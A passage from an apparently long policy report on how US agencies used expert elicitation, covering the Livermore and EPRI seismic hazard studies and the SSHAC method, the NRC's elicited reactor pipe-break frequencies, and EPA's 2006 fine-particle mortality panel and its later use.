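Each earthquake study was a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which calculates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in any year. Engineers use the resulting curve, which falls as the shaking gets stronger, to choose the earthquake a plant should withstand. The calculation needs a source model, which describes where earthquakes start and how often each size occurs, and a ground-motion model, which describes how shaking weakens with distance. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists have little data for either model and disagree about what causes them.

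Livermore interviewed many experts individually, some about earthquake sources and others about ground motion, and combined their answers for 69 sites. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into teams, and each team produced its own interpretation of the sources. For ground motion, EPRI's analysts used a weighted combination of models instead of an expert panel.

At most eastern sites, the two mean curves differed significantly, and Livermore's was higher. The medians were much closer, according to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. The gap between the means affected several policy decisions, and years of research produced no completely satisfactory explanation for it.

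The Department of Energy (DOE) had to pick a hazard curve for its own nuclear sites, so a working group there examined the Livermore and EPRI studies. The two had similar inputs and shared some experts, but differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty, and the group had doubts about each. A section of the department's 1992 standard, *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, describes a Livermore ground-motion expert identified only as LLNL-AE5. Livermore had recognized in 1987 that this expert's input could dominate the upper percentiles of the hazard, especially at rock sites. Two hazard specialists, Martin McCann and Robin McGuire, objected that the expert had used western records and questionable assumptions to build a model for the East. The working group suspected that EPRI's study, by contrast, understated the uncertainty about ground motion.

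One expert could separate the two studies' means without separating their medians. If four experts put the yearly probability of a given level of strong shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 4,800, some 20 times higher, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 percent of it. Budnitz and colleagues write that this had happened in some real studies, producing a number that nobody, including the outlying expert, thought representative of the field.

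DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) shows Livermore's mean curve for DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, both with and without LLNL-AE5. It also shows preliminary new results from Livermore, based on revised input from the seismicity experts and a narrower range of ground-motion uncertainty. The new mean was significantly lower. In the meantime, DOE declined to use either study's mean and instead applied a correction factor to the most stable estimate available. It had derived the factor from the two studies' 15th to 85th percentiles. The NRC finished a draft of the revised Livermore estimates for all 69 sites in October 1993, and Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* presented the final version.

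### The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee

The NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in early 1993. Robert Budnitz chaired the seven-member committee. Some of the sponsors wanted it to resolve the dispute between the Livermore and EPRI studies, but it decided that a better method for future studies would be more useful. Its most important conclusion was that hazard studies differ mainly because of procedure, not earth science. The committee based this judgment on long experience and did not trace the gap between the two studies to its causes.

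Estimates also change for reasons other than procedure. The NRC once used a median probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, based on 29 existing sites, as its benchmark for the design earthquakes of new plants. Preliminary results from the US Geological Survey in 2004 raised the figure for those sites to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mostly because scientists had changed their models of ground motion in the East.

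The committee found several faults in earlier studies. Often nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. Experts had too little time to argue face to face, and some complained that the method of combining their answers was a "black box". Many study teams had also committed to equal weighting before the experts answered.

The committee's remedy was to give the combined result an owner. In most studies this would be a technical integrator, a person or team who weighs the competing hypotheses and takes intellectual responsibility for the outcome. For the hardest questions the role goes to a technical facilitator/integrator, who also runs a panel. The committee defined four levels of study:

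| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical integrator | Reviews the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | Technical integrator | Also questions the scientists behind the competing hypotheses |
| 3 | Technical integrator | Also brings those scientists together to debate |
| 4 | Panel of experts under a technical facilitator/integrator | Each expert evaluates all the hypotheses, and the facilitator combines the results |

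A single project can combine study levels. The committee imagined a bridge in southeastern Illinois whose engineers needed to know the strongest shaking to expect in 500 years. A Level 1 study might be enough. If federal funding depended on whether large prehistoric earthquakes had struck the region, the sponsor could study that question at Level 3 and leave the rest at Level 1.

At every level, the aim is to represent what the whole informed technical community thinks, including how far its members disagree. "Informed" refers to the views specialists would hold if they had all seen the same data and heard the same arguments. In a Level 4 study, each panelist first gives a personal assessment and then estimates the community's distribution. Panelists evaluate every credible model, though the facilitator may temporarily ask one of them to defend a particular model.

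The committee tested parts of its approach in workshops on ground motion. After long discussion, the experts still disagreed about which single model they would choose, but the weights they assigned across the whole range of models were very similar. The committee concluded that experts who disagree about the science can often agree on how to describe the disagreement.

The committee hoped that a well-run discussion would make equal weights appropriate, provided that the experts had worked from the same models and data, were equally credible, and were a fair sample of the larger community. If the panel is not a fair sample, an outlier may deserve less weight. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this person a fifth of the total.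 If the outlier would be alone among a hundred specialists, the committee thought a weight of 1/100 would be fairer. In the invented example above, that change lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

The facilitator can also combine judgments without fixed weights. Suppose two experts give different distributions because one trusts a disputed piece of evidence and the other doesn't. NUREG-1150 would have averaged the two distributions, which takes no account of the experts' arguments. A facilitator who thinks the evidence is probably irrelevant at low values but might matter at moderate ones can draw a combined curve that reflects this, show it to the experts and publish the reasons. The committee still preferred explicit weights where they were feasible, partly because having to state them discourages extreme answers that an expert can't defend.

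This approach has drawbacks. A weight of 1/100 depends on the share of specialists who hold a view, and EPA's task force later warned against treating that share as the probability that the view is right. The committee could reply that it wanted to describe the field's knowledge for policymakers, and that it reduced an outlier's weight only when the argument was poor as well as unusual. But the facilitator and the other panelists judge the argument, and they may share a mistake. The second-stage question is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what a hypothetical, fully informed community would have believed, whereas an earthquake record can eventually test a forecast of shaking. The method therefore relies heavily on the integrator's skill and on the peer reviewers, who the committee thought should follow the most complex studies from early on.

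A National Academies panel reviewed the committee's work and thought its most important message was that selecting experts carefully and facilitating their discussions skillfully can improve a study.

### Yucca Mountain and current practice

While the committee was working, the NRC was preparing for an application to bury high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The repository had to isolate the waste for thousands of years, far longer than any experiment could run. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, advised DOE, the future applicant, to consider a formal elicitation in any of four situations:

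- data are not reasonably obtainable, or the analysis is impractical;
- the uncertainties are large and matter to whether the repository complies with the rules;
- more than one conceptual model fits the data;
- someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough.

DOE was not to substitute elicitation for data it could reasonably collect. The guidance also set out steps for an acceptable elicitation, from defining the objectives to documenting the results. It was a staff position, which does not bind an applicant as a regulation would. Nevada opposed the repository, but the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects (1996) found the draft generally responsive to the concerns it had raised about DOE's elicitation principles.

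DOE then carried out a very large earthquake study for the site. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources and the chance that faults would shift beneath the repository, and seven more experts assessed ground motion. The department applied for a license in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application two years later. The NRC has never decided whether to grant the license, so no final licensing decision has relied on these elicitations.

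The committee's procedure has become routine for reactors. NRC regulations require applicants to address uncertainty in their estimates of the earthquake a plant must withstand, through a probabilistic hazard analysis or something similar, and the NRC presents the committee's guidance as a response to that requirement. The latest edition of the NRC's guidelines dates from October 2018. Agency staff have also used a Level 2 study to work out how the soil and rock at a site change the shaking.

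The same three sponsors replaced the rival source models of the 1980s with a single model, which they developed as a Level 3 study between April 2008 and December 2011. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes the study. The NRC asked nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazard with the model, as PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reported when it came out. In a Level 3 study, the scientists debate and the integrator assigns the probabilities. No interviewer has to obtain a distribution from each expert, so such a study might not meet EPA's definition of an elicitation.

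### How often reactor pipes break

The second case began with a rule that many engineers considered too strict. The NRC's emergency cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, requires a plant to be able to cool its core after a break in any pipe of the reactor's cooling system, up to a sudden and complete break of the largest one. The largest pipes are over two feet across, and none has ever broken at an American plant. The NRC proposed an alternative rule, 50.46a, with a "transition break size". The full requirements would still apply to smaller breaks. For larger ones, a plant would still have to show that it could cool the core, but could use less pessimistic assumptions. To set the transition size, the agency needed to know how often pipes of each size break.

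The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) used expert judgment to estimate how often these accidents would happen. Counts of past events were little help for large breaks because none had occurred. Fracture mechanics, which calculates how cracks grow in metal, can handle particular kinds of failure but becomes very complex for a whole plant.

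After a pilot with its own staff, the agency assembled 12 panelists. They came from Westinghouse, the utility Exelon, two US national laboratories, the Swedish nuclear regulator, a German reactor-safety organization and several engineering firms. Each answered questions about boiling-water reactors, pressurized-water reactors or both, depending on their expertise. They considered six break sizes, defined by leak rate in gallons per minute, and plants that had run for 25, 40 and 60 years. They assumed that plants follow the regulations and that future operation will resemble the past. The questions left out large earthquakes, dropped cranes, stuck valves and leaking pump seals.

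A few of the panelists first worked out frequencies for a set of precisely defined "base cases", some from operating records and others from fracture mechanics. In the questionnaire, each panelist then chose a base case and judged how much more or less likely other failures were, giving a middle value and lower and upper bounds as ratios. As an invented example, suppose that a pipe in the base case breaks once in a million years. If a panelist thinks another system is three times as likely to fail, with bounds of 0.5 and 20, the median is 3 in a million a year, the 5th percentile is 1 in 2 million and the 95th percentile is 1 in 50,000. The analysts added up each panelist's contributions to get that person's total for each break size.

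Judging ratios to a base case is deliberate anchoring, which the organizers of NUREG-1150 had tried to prevent. Ratios are probably easier to judge than frequencies of one in a million, and the base cases tied the answers to real leaks and cracks. But many panelists chose the base cases drawn from operating experience, so an error in one of those would pass into several panelists' answers.

Each panelist then had a day-long interview with a facilitation team and could revise their answers afterwards. The analysts also corrected for overconfidence, which the NUREG-1150 project had not done. They widened the ranges of only those panelists whose ranges were unusually narrow. They had tried widening every panelist's ranges, but some versions produced increases they considered unsupportable.

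The table gives the NRC's summary estimates for plants at about 25 years of operation. Each figure is the frequency of a break of at least the listed size, per million years of operating one plant.

| Reactor type and break size | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, ½ inch | 300 | 650 | 2,300 |
| 1⅞ inches | 50 | 130 | 480 |
| 3¼ inches | 9.7 | 29 | 110 |
| 7 inches | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
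| 18 inches | 0.29 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 41 inches | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Pressurized water, ½ inch | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 1⅝ inches | 140 | 640 | 2,400 |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Only the smallest size of break has an operating record to compare with the panel's estimates. For boiling-water reactors, the record shows 550 breaks per million years, and the panel's mean estimate was 650. For pressurized-water reactors, the record shows 3,600, and the panel's mean was 7,300. Most of the pressurized-water events are ruptured steam generator tubes, for which the panel's estimate nearly matches the record. For the other small breaks, the panel's estimate is almost five times the record because the panelists expected a kind of corrosion cracking to cause more failures than it had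 so far. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, since so many panelists had started from the same operating record, and it does not directly support the estimates for large pipes.

### Which average to use

The panelists largely agreed about why pipes fail but much less about how often, and their estimates for some break sizes differed by several orders of magnitude. Their uncertainty and disagreement both grew with the size of the break, as the estimates moved further from events that had actually occurred. The summary figures use the geometric mean of the panelists' estimates, and even the column headed "mean" is the geometric mean of the individual means.

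The NRC tested its result under different assumptions about correlation, distribution shape and overconfidence. The method of combining the experts' estimates mattered most. Averaging the panelists' estimates arithmetically, or weighting their whole distributions equally as NUREG-1150 had done, significantly raised the means and 95th percentiles.

A simple model shows why the effect is largest for the biggest pipes. If the experts' estimates follow a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean depends only on how widely they are spread. The arithmetic mean is about 2.7 times the geometric mean when the 95th percentile of the estimates is 100 times the 5th, about 9 times when it is 1,000 times the 5th, and about 50 times when it is 10,000 times the 5th.

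The NRC defended the geometric mean because it came close to the panel's median and no extreme answer dominated it. The agency had wanted a kind of group consensus, and after the Livermore dispute a method that resists high outliers was understandably appealing. But the method also reduces the influence of an expert who alone sees a real danger. The usual argument for the arithmetic mean is strongest when the agency wants the expected number of breaks, for instance to multiply by the cost of an accident. The NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for all uses and left the choice to whoever applied them.

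### What became of the rule

In December 2004 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), told the NRC to revise the draft before asking for public comment. The NRC issued its *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005) the following October, with comments due by November 30. According to an NRC transcript, George Apostolakis, one of the seven members of the seismic committee, chaired the advisory subcommittee that reviewed the study and the state of the rulemaking again in November 2007.

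The Commission had suggested a frequency of about 1 in 100,000 a year as the starting point for choosing the transition break size. In the summary results, the mean frequency falls to that level at a break size between 3 and 7 inches for both types of reactor. Using the 95th percentile instead raises the range for boiling-water reactors to between 7 and 18 inches. The staff considered the full range of sensitivity results as well as the summary figures, and the proposed rule of 2005 set the transition at 14 inches for pressurized-water reactors and 20 inches for boiling-water reactors. Setting it above the summary figures gave some protection against having chosen the wrong average.

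The NRC issued a revised proposal in 2009, and the staff sent the Commission a draft final rule in December 2010, but the Commission never adopted it. The agency formally dropped the rulemaking in 2016 while cutting back its workload, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the frequencies would have survived a legal challenge.

The pipe-break frequencies have outlasted the rule. The NRC adopted frequencies based partly on the draft study for its computer models of plant risk, and analysts who later reviewed those models found several reasonable ways to interpret the elicitation, which gave different results. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Any new cooling rule that relies on these frequencies will also have to choose which average of the experts' estimates to use.

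## EPA's elicitations on deaths from fine particles, 2004 and 2006

EPA asked experts about deaths from fine particles (PM2.5), which are airborne particles 2.5 micrometers or less across. Many of them come from burning fuel. EPA had many deaths to study, unlike the NRC, which asked experts about large pipe breaks because none had ever happened. Epidemiologists had found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles, but scientists disagreed about how much of the difference the particles caused.

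The disagreement affected almost every major air rule. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetized benefits in EPA's studies of the Clean Air Act and in its analysis of a 2000 rule on diesel trucks, according to *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2004), by the consulting firm Industrial Economics. For the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, which limited power plant pollution, EPA valued the avoided deaths at $93 billion, according to *Expert Judgment about Uncertainty in PM2.5-Mortality* (Walker, Roman and colleagues, 2006).

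EPA's main estimate of these deaths came from one study of volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society. Arden Pope, an economist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues published it in 2002. EPA described the estimate's uncertainty with the study's confidence interval, which measures only the effect of chance on who died during the study. With enough volunteers, the interval would shrink almost to nothing even if the particles were harmless and some other feature of dirty cities was killing people.

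In 2002 a National Research Council committee reviewed how EPA estimated the benefits of air rules. It approved of the general method but wanted a fuller account of uncertainty. It recommended probability distributions for the main sources of uncertainty, drawn from data where possible and from formal elicitation where data were scarce or contradictory. It also advised EPA to move this work from supplementary analyses into the main one.

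EPA had used the method before. Its air-standards office first explored elicitation in the late 1970s, according to EPA's task force. In work published in 1984, Thomas Wallsten and Ronald Whitfield asked five experts how much lead reduces hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and asked six how much it lowers IQ. A 1991 study by Whitfield and others used six experts to assess the risk of chronic lung injury from ozone. The hemoglobin panel had to judge only the size of the effect, because nobody doubted that lead harms the blood, but experts on fine particles would also have to judge whether the particles cause deaths.

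### The pilot study

Scientists from EPA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) designed a pilot study with Industrial Economics. OMB therefore helped write questions whose answers would appear in analyses it would later review.

The team wanted results in time for a rule that EPA was already analyzing, so it scaled down the study and interviewed only five experts. It chose candidates from two National Research Council committees, including the one that had recommended elicitation, because the Council had already checked the members' qualifications. The team lacked the resources to hold a workshop before the interviews, and it had no time to try any method of combining the answers except equal weighting.

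Industrial Economics reduced a pool of 34 committee members to 19 and asked 11 of the most published authors in the field to nominate five each. Eight replied. Three invitees then declined, and the firm replaced them with other highly nominated candidates of similar background.

Each interview lasted six to eight hours and covered both long-term exposure and short-term peaks. For long-term exposure, the experts estimated the concentration-response coefficient, which is the percentage change in deaths for each change of 1 microgram of particles per cubic meter of air (1 µg/m³). Their medians ranged from about zero to 0.7 percent, and the equally weighted average was 0.33 percent, about half the figure in Pope's study. Two experts put the probability that long-term exposure causes deaths at 88 and 95 percent, and the other three put it at 50 percent or a little less. Two experts believed there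 was a threshold concentration below which the particles would not raise mortality.

EPA used the pilot to describe uncertainty in its analyses of a 2004 rule on non-road diesel engines, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, and 2005 guidelines on pollution controls for older industrial plants. For the non-road rule, estimates of deaths avoided in 2030 ranged from 3,900 to 18,900, depending on which expert's judgments were used. Walker and colleagues, who ran the interviews and worked on the project at EPA, presented these numbers at a 2006 workshop under the heading "We've Characterized Uncertainty. Now what?" They recommended that EPA develop internal policies for using quantitative measures of uncertainty.

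### Choosing twelve experts

EPA began a full study in late 2004 that took almost two years. The final report is Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006). The team spent 16 months on the interview protocol. It presented a draft to more than 30 scientists at a symposium and tested a later version on two EPA researchers who would not be on the panel.

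To find experts, Industrial Economics counted publications on air pollution and health and asked 32 of the most published authors to nominate ten people each. It randomly divided these authors into four groups with different instructions. For example, one group had to name the people who knew most about long-term exposure, and another the people who had done most to explain the biology. Twenty-five authors replied. The firm chose the top two names from each group and the most nominated person among the rest, for a total of nine, the limit under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

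Most of the nine experts were epidemiologists, so EPA asked the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by EPA and the motor industry, to suggest people in toxicology and medicine. Three of the people it suggested joined and five declined. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician.

Eight of the twelve had also been among the 32 nominators, although nobody could nominate himself. Some had produced the evidence that the panel would judge. Pope was a member, as was Douglas Dockery of Harvard, lead author of the Six Cities study, which compared death rates in six American cities and was EPA's other main source. The panel also included Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had led a reanalysis of both studies. Without such people, the panel would have lost much of its knowledge of the data. But scientists who have spent years defending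 a study may trust it more than outsiders would.

### The interviews

The experts received a binder and a disc with more than 150 papers. In January 2006 they met for a one-day workshop to discuss the evidence and practice giving probabilities. Eight attended all of it in person, one joined part of it by telephone and three could not come.

Katherine Walker, a specialist in elicitation, and Patrick Kinney, who studied exposure to air pollution at Columbia University, then interviewed each expert for about eight hours. They asked for the true percentage change in yearly deaths from all causes among American adults if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by 1 µg/m³ across the country. They spent half of the time on the evidence. Each expert wrote possible sources of error on cards, then sorted and ranked them by how much each might have distorted the studies he trusted.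 The interviewers also asked each expert for evidence against his own position.

The interviewers planned to ask for the extremes of each distribution first, to reduce anchoring, but some experts preferred to start with the median. Colleagues at Industrial Economics followed online and drew each distribution as the expert gave it. They also converted it into a number of deaths and charted that number beside deaths from other causes, including smoking. An expert who had given 1.6 percent could immediately see how many Americans would live longer by his estimate.

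The interviews took place between January 31 and April 28. An earlier reanalysis of the Cancer Society volunteers in Los Angeles, led by Michael Jerrett, had estimated exposure by zip code and found effects two to three times as large as the original study had. At a conference in April, while the interviews were still under way, Jerrett's team presented early results for New York that generally did not show the same increase. Experts interviewed after the conference could consider these results, and the others had to wait for a second workshop in June. Most experts thought the New York work too new and preliminary to carry much weight.

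The experts had been less strict about another unpublished analysis. The volunteers in the Cancer Society study were better educated than most Americans. Only 11 percent had not finished high school, compared with 30 percent of adults nationally in 1980. The particles seemed to harm less educated people most, so the study may have understated the national effect. At the January workshop Pope presented an unpublished calculation that raised the study's result by 30 to 50 percent to correct for this. Six experts adjusted their medians for the problem, by raising the result or by giving weight to the Six Cities study, whose participants were closer to the national average. Pope's analysis came with more detail than the New York results, which is a fair reason to treat it differently, but the panel still used unpublished work that raised the estimate while setting aside unpublished work that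 might have lowered it.

### What the experts answered

The table gives each expert's estimates of the percentage reduction in deaths for a fall of 1 µg/m³ in the higher part of the concentration range. Industrial Economics let the experts either include their doubts about causation in their distributions or report them separately, and the last column shows who included them.

| Expert | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability that particles cause deaths | Doubt included? |
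|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 95% | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 98% | No |
| C | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| D | 0.35 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 95% | No |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 99% | No |
| F | 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 100% | Yes |
| G | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 70% | No |
| H | 0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 90% | Yes |
| I | 0.38 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 95% | No |
| J | 0.15 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 99% | Yes |
| K | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 35% | No |
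| L | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 99% | No |

Eleven experts' medians fell within the range given in the report's summary, 0.7 to 1.6 percent, but Expert E's was 2.0 percent. Expert K's median was 0.7 percent only above 16 µg/m³, and 0.4 percent below that.

Most of the medians lie between the 0.6 percent of the Cancer Society study and the 1.3 percent of the original Six Cities study, because nearly all the experts started from these two studies. Nine experts adjusted for errors in measuring exposure. The Cancer Society study had often used one monitor for a whole metropolitan area, and random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Some experts raised the Cancer Society result for this reason, while others reached similar numbers by giving more weight to Six Cities, which had measured exposure more finely.

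Ten of the twelve experts put the probability of causation at 90 percent or more. They pointed out that different kinds of study agreed, that the main results had held up under reanalysis, and that deaths had fallen after Dublin and other places cut their pollution. In an experiment on mice, long exposure to particles had also worsened disease in the arteries, which suggested a biological mechanism. Experts G and K, who put the probability at 70 and 35 percent, said that statistical associations were not enough and questioned whether the mouse results applied to people at ordinary concentrations. Expert K also suspected that the human studies had not fully accounted for smoking.

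Only Expert K included a threshold, and he thought there was a 50 percent chance that one existed. If one did, he gave an 80 percent chance that it was at or below 5 µg/m³ and a 20 percent chance that it was between 5 and 10. The other eleven agreed that each person may have a safe level, but said that people differ so much in health and genes that a whole population probably has none. Experts B, F and L gave separate distributions for low concentrations, but these differed only modestly from their distributions for higher ones.

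The experts' ranges were nearly always wider than the confidence intervals of the leading studies. Industrial Economics took this as a sign that the process had captured uncertainty that the intervals left out. That is plausible, but a wider range can still miss the true value. The team used no seed questions because it doubted that it could find ones equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists, so it could not measure which experts' ranges were reliable.

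### What the percentages mean in deaths

In the mid-2000s about 2.4 million American adults died each year. If a fall of 1 µg/m³ reduces deaths by 0.7 percent, the number avoided is

2,400,000 × 0.007 = 16,800 a year.

At 1.6 percent it is 38,400, and at Expert E's 2.0 percent it is 48,000.

These figures assume that the particles cause the deaths. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.7 percent, with a range evenly spread around it, but puts the probability of causation at 35 percent. Then there is a 65 percent chance that cleaner air avoids no deaths, and the expected number is

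(0.35 × 16,800) + (0.65 × 0) = 5,880 a year.

The median falls to zero, because zero now has more than half of the probability. The 95th percentile of Expert K's distribution above 16 µg/m³ falls only from 1.3 percent to about 1.1 percent, or from roughly 31,000 deaths to 26,000. The median alone would therefore suggest that the rule saves no lives, and the 95th percentile alone would barely reflect his doubts. The expected value is usually the right input for a cost-benefit analysis because it accounts for both the chance that the rule saves no lives and the chance that it saves some.

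Expert K's actual estimate was lower. His median was 0.4 percent for the interviewers' own example, a fall from 12 to 11 µg/m³. That gives 9,600 deaths if the particles cause them, and about 3,400 after allowing for his doubts. His threshold makes no difference here, because he thought it could not be above 10 µg/m³. Expert G's median of 1.0 percent and 70 percent probability of causation give 16,800 expected deaths, the same as for an expert certain of a 0.7 percent effect.

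The twelve experts' medians average about 1.05 percent, or 25,000 deaths a year, once those that did not already include the expert's probability of causation are multiplied by it. Removing Expert K raises the average by about 8 percent, and removing Expert E lowers it by about as much. Industrial Economics found the same changes when it combined the full distributions to test each expert's influence. It concluded that no single expert dominated and that adding more would tell EPA little, since they all relied on the same few studies.

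The change from the pilot was much larger. The pilot's average of 0.33 percent would give about 7,900 deaths, less than a third as many, though the two questions differed slightly. Industrial Economics attributed the increase mainly to new research, but said that the different panel may also have contributed. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because the team did not ask the pilot's panel to consider the new research.

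### The argument over causation

The longest discussion at the June workshop was about how to include doubts about causation. The team had planned to multiply each distribution by the expert's probability of causation, as in the calculation above. Some experts objected that they could not keep the two judgments apart, so multiplying them might count the same doubt twice. Another thought a percentage for causation was too precise and wanted categories instead. Expert A then asked the team to treat his distribution as already including his doubts.

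Expert E raised his probability of causation from 95 to 99 percent after a colleague explained that the remaining 5 percent was the chance that the particles had no effect at all, which Expert E thought was less likely than that. For concentrations below 10 µg/m³, Expert L lowered the probability from 99 to 75 percent because there was so little evidence at those levels. Both changes were reasonable, but they show that some experts had given a number before they had settled what it meant. The clairvoyance test, which checks whether an all-knowing being could answer a question, is supposed to catch this. Such a being could easily say whether fine particles kill people, but the experts had also wondered at what concentration, and whether the question was about particles alone or the pollution that accompanies them.

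Industrial Economics left the combined distributions out of its report because several experts were uncomfortable with them. It also declined to average the experts' judgments into one result. Reviewers of the pilot had disagreed about averaging, and EPA's Science Advisory Board wanted the individual judgments shown first. The panel was not a statistical sample of scientists, so weighting its members equally might exaggerate a rare opinion.

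### How EPA used the results

In the fall of 2006, EPA tightened its daily limit on fine particles from 65 to 35 µg/m³ and kept its annual limit at 15. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these national limits. The regulatory impact analysis (RIA) could therefore inform the public and OMB, but EPA could not lawfully base the limit on it.

EPA ran each expert's distribution through its benefits model separately, without pooling them, and showed the results alongside estimates from the cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years. Estimates of deaths avoided each year ranged from about 1,200 to nearly 13,000, depending on the expert. The ends of the range presumably came from Experts K and E, who had pulled the average furthest in the earlier test. EPA put the benefits at between about $9 billion and $75 billion a year in 2020, and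 the costs at about $5.4 billion.

Benefits exceeded costs even using the most skeptical expert's estimate, so EPA did not have to choose among the experts. If the limit had cost $20 billion, their estimates would have led to different conclusions about whether it was worthwhile, and EPA would have needed a pooled estimate or a reason to prefer some experts to others.

The expert results appeared in EPA's analyses for several years, but the agency increasingly used them as a check on estimates from cohort studies. Its 2012 analysis of the annual limit took its main estimates from new follow-ups of the Cancer Society and Six Cities studies. When EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 µg/m³ in 2024, it used a study of people on Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, and a national health survey. EPA never repeated the elicitation, so the experts' estimates did not reflect evidence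 that emerged after 2006.

### Comparison with later studies

Cohort studies published since 2006 partly test the panel's estimates. A longer follow-up of the Cancer Society volunteers, published in 2009, again found about 0.6 percent more deaths for each additional 1 µg/m³. A 2012 follow-up of the Six Cities participants found a little over 1.3 percent. A 2017 study of about 60 million people on Medicare found about 0.7 percent, and a 2020 review for the World Health Organization, which combined studies from many countries, estimated about 0.8 percent.

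Ten of the twelve medians in the table are above 0.8 percent, so most of the panel seems to have guessed somewhat high. The likely reason is that the experts corrected the Cancer Society result upward for education and exposure, while the national studies have mostly stayed closer to the uncorrected result. The ranges did better, with eleven of the twelve including 0.8 percent. The exception is Expert E's, which starts at 1.0. At low concentrations Expert K's range, which ends at 0.7, also misses. These results roughly match the average of about one miss in ten expected from well-calibrated 90 percent ranges. The match is only limited evidence of good calibration, because the experts had read the same studies and one shared mistake could have moved all their ranges together.

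The Medicare study is more informative about low concentrations. Among people whose exposure stayed below 12 µg/m³, the effect per microgram was nearly twice as large as in the whole group. This is evidence against a threshold near that level and against the flatter slope that Experts F and K gave for cleaner air.

The later studies are weaker evidence about causation. Most of them compare people in dirtier and cleaner places, so any bias common to such comparisons could affect them as it affected the earlier studies. Researchers have since also found an effect using statistical methods meant to imitate an experiment, so Expert K's 35 percent looks too low. But nobody has observed the true coefficient, and a cohort study can test the panel's estimate only as well as it measures that coefficient.

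### EPA's position in 2026

On January 12, 2026, EPA published a regulatory impact analysis with a rule on new combustion turbines, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reported in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier practice had often given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The American Bar Association had used the same phrase in 2003 to warn against elicited probabilities.

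EPA also argued that its earlier analyses had misled people by giving specific estimates without ranges. Carrier Management (2026) reports this argument alongside a Biden-era estimate that a fine-particle rule would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and return as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. The criticism applies fairly to headline figures like these, but not to the 2006 analysis, which gave a separate distribution for each expert and a tenfold range of deaths. The elicitation reduced false precision, as the National Research Council had intended when it recommended the method.

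The agency also argued that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. Four of the 2006 experts would have agreed in part. Expert L was less sure of causation below 10 µg/m³, and at lower concentrations Expert B widened his range and Experts F and K reduced their medians. The other eight used one distribution for all concentrations down to 4 µg/m³. The Medicare results have since strengthened the evidence for harm in cleaner air.

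Critics say the change could make it easier to roll back regulations, according to Michigan Public (2026). Gizmodo's *EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules* quotes Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, as saying that ignoring public health benefits would be "anathema to the very mission of EPA". EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, answered that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets limits, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing an effect does not mean ignoring it. However, Health Policy Watch reports that the turbine analysis contains no estimate of health benefits.

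EPA says it will resume monetizing once its updated models meet "rigorous" standards. Until then, anyone who subtracts a rule's costs from its monetized benefits counts the avoided deaths as zero. None of the twelve experts gave an expected effect of zero. Even by Expert K's estimate, a nationwide fall of 1 µg/m³ would avoid about 3,400 deaths a year, worth some $34 billion at $10 million per death.

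## How OMB's peer-review rules treat elicited evidence

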